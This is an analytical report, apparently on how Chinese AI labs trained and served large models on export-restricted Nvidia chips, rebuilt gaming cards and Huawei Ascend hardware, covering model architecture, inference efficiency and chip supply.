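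DeepSeek's figures also give a rough upper limit on how much the slow links slowed training. If full-speed NVLink had freed all 20 reserved blocks and eliminated the bubble, the run would have been about 30% faster, as if DeepSeek had owned some 600 more H800s. This estimate is probably too high, since SK Telecom's example suggests that most of those blocks would have stayed reserved. But it leaves out the engineers' time and any better model design that the links ruled out.

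The number of chips was probably a tighter limit than the speed of the links. DeepSeek designed a network for up to 16,384 chips, using two layers of switches instead of the usual three, which lowered the estimated network cost per chip from $7,500 to $4,390. It installed just over 2,000 chips, about an eighth of the network's capacity, "due to policy and regulatory constraints", according to Zhao and colleagues.

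Engineers were able to train a leading model on chips with full computing speed and slower links by designing the model around them, which supports BIS's decision in October 2023 to stop relying on interconnect speed. These methods of reducing communication between chips would not make up for the slow arithmetic of the H20, which Nvidia sold in China afterwards.

### What later models kept and changed

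Later Chinese developers kept using mixture of experts and made it sparser. The table applies the rule of six to models whose developers have published the amount of training text. The resulting estimates leave out attention and all training after the main run.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
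| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, also trained Kimi K2 on H800s. The H800 had been restricted for almost two years by then, but the company could have used chips imported earlier. The reading notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) report that Moonshot used 16 pipeline stages, like DeepSeek, but spread each layer's experts over 16 chips rather than 64. With eight chips per server, each token's data goes to at most two servers, which limits traffic between servers as DeepSeek's method did, but without restricting the router.

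Moonshot's main addition was MuonClip, a new optimiser (the procedure that turns the model's errors into corrections). The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own history. MuonClip is based on Muon, which adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the correction so that a few strong patterns do not dominate it. Muon lets a model learn more from each token but can make large runs unstable, so Moonshot added a step that restrains attention scores when they grow too large. Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the error.

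Stable training reduces the chip time a model needs, because engineers may have to return to an earlier saved version and repeat work after a sharp jump in the loss. Learning more from each token also reduces chip time. These savings have little to do with slow links, and Arcee also used the Muon optimizer.

Moonshot also built *Kimi K2.5* (2026) by continuing to train K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, rather than starting from scratch. This additional training took roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

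DeepSeek trained its fourth generation of models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with the Muon optimizer, which created a new communication problem. Muon needs each complete matrix of gradients (the corrections to the model's weights) in one place, but standard training software splits it across many chips. DeepSeek therefore assigned whole matrices to individual chips. It also halved the traffic from gradients for the model's experts by sending them in 16 bits instead of 32.

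DeepSeek kept an adjusted version of DualPipe but removed the limit of four servers per token. Part of the reason may be that each token now goes to six experts, so it can reach at most six servers even without a limit. The experts are also 50% wider in V4-Pro than in V3, so each one does 50% more arithmetic for every byte it receives.

DeepSeek also overlapped computation and communication more finely. Its new code splits the experts in a layer into small waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the data for the next and sends back the results of the last. DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times over strong existing code, but only for running models, not for training them. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so it is unclear from these tests which it used to train V4.

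From this work DeepSeek derived a rule for how fast links need to be. For V4-Pro, a chip can hide all of its communication between experts if

computing speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

By this rule, each GB per second of bandwidth can hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800's NVLink, at 200 GB per second in one direction, would be enough for about 1,200 trillion operations per second, more than three times the average speed of the V3 run. An InfiniBand card, at 50 GB per second, would be enough for about 310 trillion, slightly less than that average. If the rule is right, the links that matter for this kind of model are those between servers, while the US export controls of 2022 led Nvidia to slow down the links within servers.

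Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3. At V3's speed, it would have needed almost 8 million H800-hours, or 160 days on the same cluster. The run was also less smooth than V3's, with sudden jumps in the error that DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. The router seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to have the router choose experts using slightly older model parameters. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is active, so the software turns it on only after a jump and later turns it off.

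Alibaba's engineers made training more stable in order to speed it up. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a gate that rescales the signal passed from layer to layer. This made training stable enough to use larger batches of text, which raised throughput. Larger batches also suit slow links, because copies of a model exchange their corrections once per batch, so doubling the batch size halves the number of exchanges. DeepSeek raised its maximum batch size from 63 million tokens in V3 to 94 million in V4-Pro.

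The largest of these models is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, of which each token uses 16. That is twice as many per token as in DeepSeek-V3, but the experts work on compressed data, with 3,584 numbers per token instead of 7,168. If the chips compress the data before sending it, each token creates the same traffic per layer as in DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot also wrote communication code, MoonEP, and published it for others to use. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, MoonEP balances the load between chips perfectly.

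## How did engineers run models on weaker or modified chips?

The H20 was poor for training but suited part of the work of running finished models. Chinese engineers redesigned models to need less memory, shared chips among many models and rebuilt gaming cards for servers.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. It processes many tokens at once, so the chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, and computing speed limits how fast prefill runs. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that an A100 leaves about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle while reading a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.

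In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of this phase because the chip has to reread the parameters for every token. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) estimates that an H100 uses less than 0.2% of its computing speed during decode.

The table compares the H20 with the H100 for a single user of a dense model with 60 billion 8-bit parameters, assuming both chips run at their theoretical peak.

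| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 1,000-token prompt | 0.06 s | 0.4 s |
| Read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Generate a 500-token answer | 9.0 s | 7.5 s |

With a 500-token answer, the H20 finishes first if the prompt is shorter than about 4,200 tokens. Coding agents and similar tools often send far longer prompts, so the H20 is less suitable for them.

The H20's advantage in generation also shrinks as an operator serves more users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. In this example, an H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and an H100 does at about 295.

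### The H20 in production

The best public figures come from Ant Group, the Chinese company that runs the payment service Alipay and uses H20s on a very large scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Together with SGLang* that a server with eight H20s could read 16,500 tokens per second or generate 5,700 with DeepSeek's R1. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and needs about 74 billion operations per token, so reading at that speed already uses about half the server's theoretical peak computing power, and better software could at most double the speed.

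LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a server with eight H100s read 52,300 tokens per second and generated 22,300. The H20 server read tokens about a third as fast and generated them about a quarter as fast. These ratios are rough because the tests used different prompt lengths and response times, but they show that the H20 can lose its advantage in generation when many people share it.

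Ant Group sells faster responses as a separate tier. On its basic service, each chip handles 48 requests at once and generates 714 tokens per second in total, and a user waits up to 70 milliseconds per token. On the fastest tier, each chip handles 12 requests at once and the wait is under 30 milliseconds, but the chip's total output falls to 423 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding can use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle during generation. A small draft model, or an extra layer of the main one, predicts the next few tokens. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those that match its own. With one request per chip, Zhang and colleagues raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second by predicting three tokens ahead instead of one. With 32 requests per chip, longer predictions cut total output by 18% because the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity.

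### Latent attention

To generate a token, a model also uses information from the earlier text. It stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The key is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information the model uses from it. This key-value cache avoids recalculating the lists, but it grows with the text and takes up memory and bandwidth.

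Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

DeepSeek's latent attention stores one compressed list of 512 numbers per layer instead, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. During training, the model learns how to compress keys and values into this list and how to recover what it needs from them. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so a token takes

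61 × (512 + 64) × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

Zhao and colleagues report that the cache for a text of 131,072 tokens takes about 9 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and 68 GB with Llama. An H20 has to read the cache from its memory for every new token, which it could do in 2.3 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 17 milliseconds for Llama.

The saving also lets a server handle more users at once. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB, which is more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s. Eight H20s have 768 GB, which leaves up to 97 GB for caches. That is enough for ten texts of that length with latent attention, but only one with a cache as large as Llama's.

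Latent attention requires extra arithmetic, which is the H20's weakest area. Zhang and colleagues found it slower than ordinary attention for reading long sequences, so their software picks one of two ways to do the calculation based on the number and length of the requests.

### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes each entry in the cache smaller, but the model still processes every one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced sparse attention to avoid this. A small, fast component called an indexer scores every earlier token for relevance. The full attention calculation then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is one in 64 at the end of a 131,072-token text.

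The indexer still scans the whole text, but with much less arithmetic and in 8-bit numbers. The model also has to keep the whole cache, because a token that is irrelevant now may matter later. Sparse attention in this version therefore saved computation and bandwidth, but not storage.

DeepSeek added the method to an existing model. It first trained only the indexer to approximate the full attention scores, using 2.1 billion tokens, and then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor in DeepSeek's tests and scored four points higher in an independent test on long texts. This is fairly good evidence that the method loses little quality, since the two models were otherwise almost the same.

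The next generation also reduced cache storage. In *DeepSeek-V4*, some layers merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then select the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and use all the merged entries. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek calculates that for a million-token text, V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its cache, despite having more active parameters.

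In September 2026, DeepSeek reduced the cache further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Groups of layers share one cache, which the model stores in 4-bit numbers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. A million tokens would take 0.9 GB, compared with 70 GB in V3's format.

The new design also reduces the work in the reading phase, where the H20 is weakest. Most prompt tokens go through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, and the later layers build their caches from the twentieth layer's output. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token to read and 16 billion to generate. DeepSeek reports better results than with V4-Flash, but the new model is larger and was trained on more text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the compression made the results worse.

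DeepSeek says it made these changes because of the growing use of agents, which read far more than they write. It does not cite export controls as a reason. Any laboratory would want the same savings, but they matter more to one that can't easily buy more chips.

### Four-bit models on chips without four-bit arithmetic

Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate directly in FP4, a 4-bit format, but the H20 can't. The H20 can still store a model in 4 bits and convert the numbers as it uses them, which saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how Ant Group did this with DeepSeek's largest model.

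V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would take up 1.6 terabytes and need two eight-chip servers, even with the later version of the H20, which has 141 GB of memory. Storing most of the parameters at 4 bits lets the model fit on one server. Serving one user with speculative decoding, that server generated up to 271 tokens per second. The best reported figure for Nvidia's B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, or 1.42 times as many, although the B300 has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 46 times the peak computing speed in the formats used.

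That comparison shows the H20 at its best. With a million-token text, the same server slowed to 183 tokens per second and had memory for only one user. Reading such a text took 43.7 seconds, even with 32 chips. Under a heavier load with short texts, a server generated about 4,700 tokens per second in total, or about 36 per user.

The 4-bit version answered 95.5% of 1,000 school mathematics problems correctly, just above Ant Group's threshold of 95%. This is a weak test, because such problems are easy for current models and might not reveal a loss of accuracy on harder ones. But DeepSeek had trained V4 to work with 4-bit experts, so a large loss would be surprising.

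### Different chips for different phases

If the same chip reads prompts and generates answers, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Large operators therefore usually use separate chips for the two tasks. One group reads the prompt and sends the finished key-value cache to another, which generates the answer. DeepSeek does this, according to Zhao and colleagues, and so does Ant Group, which uses 16 H20s to read prompts for every 16 that generate answers.

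How best to divide chips between reading prompts and generating answers depends on the length of the prompts. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), engineers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University calculated the division for 96 H20s, assuming prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The best split was 72 chips for reading and 24 for generating. For this kind of work, most of an H20 cluster would be reading prompts, which the chip does badly.

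Moonshot's remedy was to use faster chips for reading prompts. In its example, 32 H200s read the prompts longer than 19,400 tokens, about half of the total, and 64 H20s do everything else. This mixed cluster could handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s. The engineers calculated these totals from the measured speeds of the two phases, so nobody has shown the gain under real traffic. Sending every prompt to the H200s gave a gain of only 16%, because it left the H20s underused.

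At equal cost, the gain from the better arrangement falls to about 15%, which implies that Moonshot priced an H200 at roughly two H20s. The gain would disappear if an H200 cost as much as about 2.6 H20s, so a company that pays a large mark-up for smuggled H200s might do better to buy more H20s.

The two groups of chips can be in different buildings if the model's cache is small enough. Models with conventional attention produce so much cache that sending it needs a very fast network. A server with eight H200s running one such model, the Chinese MiniMax-M2.5, produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second from 32,000-token prompts. Moonshot's test model, which uses latent attention in a quarter of its layers and a method with a fixed-size memory in the rest, produces about 3 gigabits per second. An ordinary link between data centres can carry that, so a company with H200s in one city and H20s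 in another could use them together.

Engineers can also split the generation phase itself between different chips. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) describes a cluster in which H20s handle attention, which needs bandwidth to read the caches, while cheaper L40S cards run the experts. This works because the system collects tokens from many users before passing them to the experts, so the L40S cards have enough arithmetic to do.

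The same approach could combine Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones, which may appeal to operators because officials reportedly want them to favour domestic processors for inference. The main difficulty is that chips from different makers may arrange the cache differently in memory or divide it among a different number of chips. Engineers at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE built a transfer system that handles these differences. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system let chips from different vendors split the two phases of running one model.

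This is evidence that mixed fleets can work, but not that they are common. They are also harder to manage, because chips suited to only one phase may stand idle when demand changes. In a cluster of identical chips, an operator can move a server from reading to generating.

### Aegaeon: sharing chips among rarely used models

Chinese operators left some chips nearly idle by reserving them for unpopular models. Alibaba Cloud's marketplace offered 779 models on about 30,000 chips. About 94% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the chips, or about 5,300. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets such models share chips.

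Simply loading several models onto one chip doesn't help much, because its memory typically holds only two or three. Earlier systems swapped models in and out, but waited until a model had finished its answer. Xiang and colleagues show why that is too slow. If each of M models receives λ requests per second, and an answer takes T seconds, the average number of models at work is

M × (1 − e^(−λT))

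In Alibaba's data, each model received a request about every 27 seconds on average and took about 17 seconds to answer it, and about 46 of every 100 models were busy at any time. An operator who waited for answers to finish before switching a chip to another model would still need nearly one chip for every two models.

Aegaeon interrupts a model mid-answer, saves its key-value cache, loads another model and returns to the first later. The chip generates tokens faster than the service's guaranteed rate, so the system can release the surplus during the pause and users need not notice it. With ordinary software, these swaps could take tens of seconds. Alibaba cut the delay to under a second by keeping models in the server's main memory, reusing parts of the running software and loading the next model in advance. In a laboratory test, ten H800s generated answers for up to 70 models, while six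 more processed the prompts.

Alibaba then tried the system in its marketplace for more than three months. It served 47 models with 213 H20s instead of 1,192, a reduction of 82%. Over a 70-hour period, the chips' average utilisation was 48%, up from 13–34%, and Alibaba saw no breaches of its response-time targets. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has put the core technologies into regular use.

The saving was so large because the chips had been nearly idle. If the average of 0.037 requests per second applies to each model, all 47 together received fewer than two requests per second, and a single busy chip can handle several per second. Sharing would save few chips for a popular model that keeps its chips busy, and none for a training run. If Alibaba saved 82% of the chips reserved for its rarely used models, it would free about 15% of its whole fleet.

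The trial also compared Aegaeon with a weak alternative, giving each model its own chips. In laboratory tests, Aegaeon handled 2 to 2.5 times as many requests as other sharing systems. Under the strictest targets (two seconds to the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one), it did no better than MuxServe, a rival that keeps models permanently loaded. The largest model in the trial had 72 billion parameters, so the trial is a poor guide to sharing chips among models with more than a trillion.

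### Gaming cards with twice the memory

Nvidia's RTX 4090 is a gaming card with fast arithmetic but only 24 GB of memory. The United States stopped its export to China on 17 November 2023. According to Club386's *This is what Chinese AI RTX 4090 looks like*, Nvidia rushed a large number to China before that date, and Chinese factories then removed the chips and soldered them onto new boards. The rebuilt cards are thinner, and a single fan blows air through them lengthwise, so several fit side by side in a server.

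Later versions also have twice the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* describes a card with memory on both sides of a board that resembles the older RTX 3090's. The card sold in Russia for about $4,400. According to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*, a 48 GB version of the slightly slower 4090D cost about $2,500 in China, compared with $7,000 for the RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's professional card with the same amount of memory. Overclock3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D* reports that Chinese cloud companies use the 48 GB 4090D and RTX 4080 Supers rebuilt with 32 GB. TweakTown gives a rental price of $0.03 per hour for the rebuilt 4080 Super, which would barely pay for the electricity and is probably not typical.

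The extra memory lets a rebuilt 4090 run larger models, but it doesn't speed up the card. The blogger main-horse tested one in *4090 48gb* and found it faster than the RTX 6000 Ada, which generated 33 tokens per second and read its memory at 850 GB per second, about a fifth of the H20's rate. The test used 26.7 GB of memory, more than an unmodified 4090 has. A 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form would also fit, since it needs about 35 GB. At the bandwidth measured on the RTX 6000 Ada, a card running that model could generate at most 24 tokens per second for one user.

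Larger models have to run on several cards, but the 4090 has no NVLink. Data therefore travels between cards through the server's ordinary slots, at no more than 32 GB per second in each direction, compared with 450 for the H20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need at least 17 of the rebuilt cards in 4-bit form, and they would spend much of their time waiting for one another. Du, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Efficient LLM Serving on Commodity GPU Clusters with Data-Reduced Cross-Instance Orchestration* that clusters of ordinary cards also lack the fast network needed to read prompts and generate replies on separate machines. The cards are therefore best suited to models that fit on one or a few of them.

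The reliability of these rebuilt cards is harder to judge. In Hardware Corner's *First Teardown*, one card's processor ran at about 70°C and its memory at 86°C under load, while its fan reached 65 decibels. Those temperatures are acceptable, but a short test of one card can't show how often such cards fail after a year of constant use. The cards contain second-hand chips soldered at least twice and run altered firmware that probably relies on leaked Nvidia tools, so buyers can't expect Nvidia to repair them.

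## How far have Huawei's chips replaced Nvidia's?

Chinese companies use Huawei's Ascend chips for a growing part of their inference, but few have shown that they can train a large model on them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Ascends and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascends were handling substantial live traffic for one of its current models.

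Each of Huawei's Ascend chips has much less computing power than one of Nvidia's best chips, so Huawei connects more of them. The number of chips it can make limits this approach, and memory currently seems to be the scarcest component.

### Slower processors with plenty of memory

The table gives commonly listed specifications, rounded, and for the 950 series the speed that Huawei has announced.

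| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 750 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | up to 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

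The 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, contains two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), while the 910B contains one. On paper, a 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's 8-bit speed, similar memory bandwidth and 60% more memory.

It is less suited to training because it doesn't support FP8. Its 8-bit numbers are integers, which are evenly spaced and so can't represent very large and very small values together. Integers work well enough for running a finished model, but developers usually train in 16 bits on such a chip, which is half as fast as using 8 bits.

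The 950 series supports FP8 and 4-bit formats, but its 8-bit arithmetic is slower than the 910C's. Its two versions, the 950PR and 950DT, use the same processor. The 950PR has cheaper memory and is meant for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, while the 950DT has faster memory for generating text and for training, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

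Some published rankings place Huawei's 950PR higher than its specifications justify. The market researcher TrendForce relays a Chinese firm's view that it sits between the H100 and the H200. Those two chips have the same computing speed, and the 950PR has about half that speed and half the H100's memory bandwidth. domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race* cites a more plausible Reuters assessment, that the 950PR clearly outperforms the H20 but trails the H200. But the 950PR can't outperform the H20 on every task, because the H20 has 2.5 times its memory bandwidth.

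### CloudMatrix 384: more chips in one machine

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips so that they work almost like a single server. Nvidia's nearest equivalent, the NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips. The table uses the comparison in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), also for SemiAnalysis. The kilowatt figures assume that an NVL72 draws about 140 kW.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
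|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Power | about 570 kW | about 140 kW | 4.1 |

Each Ascend performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while each Blackwell performs 2,500 trillion, or 3.2 times as many. Huawei uses 5.3 times as many chips, so its system is 1.7 times as fast.

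That result depends on comparing one machine of each type. Two NVL72s, with 144 chips in total, would be faster than one CloudMatrix and use half the power. Nvidia's lead is also larger in 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips perform directly and the 910C does not.

The chips in a large machine are only useful if they can exchange data quickly. CloudMatrix has 48 servers with eight Ascends each. Every server contains seven switch chips, each connected to 16 more in separate racks, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow. Each outer switch has 48 ports, one for every server. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and the added delay is under a microsecond.

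This removes the bottleneck between servers that DeepSeek had to design around on its H800s. Zuo and colleagues could spread DeepSeek's R1 over 320 dies with one expert on each, whereas DeepSeek generated text on 144 H800s with three experts on each.

The network is expensive, though. Nvidia keeps its 72 chips in one rack and connects them with copper cables, which work only over short distances. Huawei needs 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it, because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power, according to Patel and colleagues.

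CloudMatrix also uses about 2.5 times as much energy per operation as the NVL72. (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 2.3 times.) Each chip draws roughly 1.5 kW, or about 13,000 kilowatt-hours over a year of continuous use, which would cost around $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is small compared with the price of an AI chip, and China has been adding power stations quickly, so Patel and colleagues are probably right that the extra consumption does not limit Huawei much.

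Huawei's tests suggest that the design works well for inference. The table gives tokens per second per chip for R1 or V3, which share an architecture.

| Chip | Reading prompts | Generating text | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,060 | 710 | Ant Group |
| H800 | 4,030 | 1,850 | DeepSeek |
| Ascend 910C | 6,690 | 1,940 | Huawei |
| H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 | LMSYS |

The 910C processed prompts about as fast as an H100 and generated text about 30% more slowly. It was roughly three times as fast as the H20 at both tasks. The comparison is rough because prompt lengths and response times differed, and DeepSeek's figures are averages from live service while Huawei's come from a benchmark. When the engineers required each token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, the 910C's output fell to 538 tokens per second.

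### The dies from TSMC and the memory from Samsung

AI chips like the 910C combine processor dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Huawei got its first large supplies of both from abroad.

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei got around them by buying about $500 million of wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. The evidence that Huawei's chips contain TSMC dies is stronger than the evidence that Sophgo supplied them. According to the same article, the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained Huawei's 910B and 910C chips, and every one contained TSMC dies.

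*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together, those chips would need a little over 2 million dies. If the estimates are right, TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years, so shipments up to 2025 are weak evidence of what China could make for itself.

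Huawei also benefited from advance notice of the memory controls. BIS announced them on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the meantime. Patel and colleagues estimate China's whole stockpile at 13 million stacks. Each 910C uses eight, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

### What limits production now

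SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can now make the dies itself, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that only about 40% were usable. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so a standard wafer fits about 80, of which about 32 would be usable. Each 910C needs two dies, so making a million in a year would take 62,500 wafers, or about 5,200 a month.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A million 910Cs would use less than a tenth of that capacity, or less than a fifth if the yield were only 20%. Huawei would have to compete with other customers for it, but the calculation supports the view that SMIC is no longer the main obstacle.

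They expected memory to be the limit instead. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They predicted that without smuggled memory, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

This forecast was too low. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), the Chinese financial news site 中财网's summary of analysts' research. That gave Huawei 28% of the Chinese market, measured by number of chips rather than computing power. Huawei may have had more memory in stock than SemiAnalysis believed, or obtained more from smugglers. It has also introduced its own memory.

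Nobody outside Huawei seems to know who makes that memory. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that Huawei has not named a source and that no Chinese manufacturer produces HBM in volume yet. The 950PR uses slower memory, which may explain why Huawei could produce that chip in quantity first.

Memory was apparently still short in November. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, cites a report by The Information that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory, and had told some that its next chip, the 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China. Both say they comply, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

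The same report describes how smugglers exploit a gap in those US rules, which restrict HBM sold on its own but restrict a finished package only if its processor is powerful enough. A packaging firm attaches HBM to a processor too weak to attract buyers, so the package can be shipped to Hong Kong. Couriers carry it to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder to remove the memory and throw the processor away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

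A Shenzhen broker said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei's 960DT will have 288 GB of memory. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 GB, the memory for a single chip would cost $32,000 to $48,000. A whole Nvidia B200, including its share of a smuggled server, cost $52,000 to $61,000 in 2025. The Information, which reported the HBM3E price, relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no volumes, so the price is better evidence of a shortage than of how much memory gets past export controls.

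Defects reduce supply further. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, which is why the chip has so many versions.

中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) reports that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, but that large supplies of the 950DT were due only around the turn of the year. It gives production rather than demand as the main constraint. The shortage affects training more than inference because the 950DT, the version meant for training, needs the faster memory.

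### Training on Ascends

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's own Pangu team, is the most detailed account of a large training run on Ascend chips. The model is a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, which makes it close in size to DeepSeek-V3. Huawei says it performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

To suit the model's shape to the chip, the engineers simulated about 10,000 designs on the 910B and picked the fastest. Ascend chips have a lot of computing speed relative to their links and memory bandwidth, so the chosen design had fewer, wider layers, which do more arithmetic for each byte they move. In the simulation, it trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical design with five more layers.

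Early runs on about 4,000 chips reached only 18.9% utilisation. The team found that the chips waited for one another, ran short of memory, and sat idle when the router sent too many tokens to a few experts.

- To reduce waiting, the software separated traffic between servers from traffic within them and overlapped both with computation.
- To save memory, it recalculated some intermediate results and moved others temporarily to the server's main memory.
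- To balance the load, it predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips.

Utilisation rose to 30%, and about 6,000 chips then processed 1.46 million tokens per second.

That is an important result, but it also shows how far the 910B was behind Nvidia's H800. Each Ascend processed 243 tokens per second, while each of DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540 with a model that had nearly the same number of active parameters. By this measure, 6,000 Ascends did the work of roughly 950 H800s, and would have needed 117 days to process the text that DeepSeek's 2,048 chips processed in 54. The gap arose partly because the 910B was slower and partly because DeepSeek could use FP8 and Huawei could not.

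Huawei's 30% is also not directly comparable with the 35% calculated for DeepSeek-V3. Under the rule of six operations per active parameter, each Ascend performed about 57 trillion useful operations per second, or roughly 15% of the 910B's commonly listed 16-bit speed. Huawei presumably counted work that the rule leaves out, such as attention over long texts.

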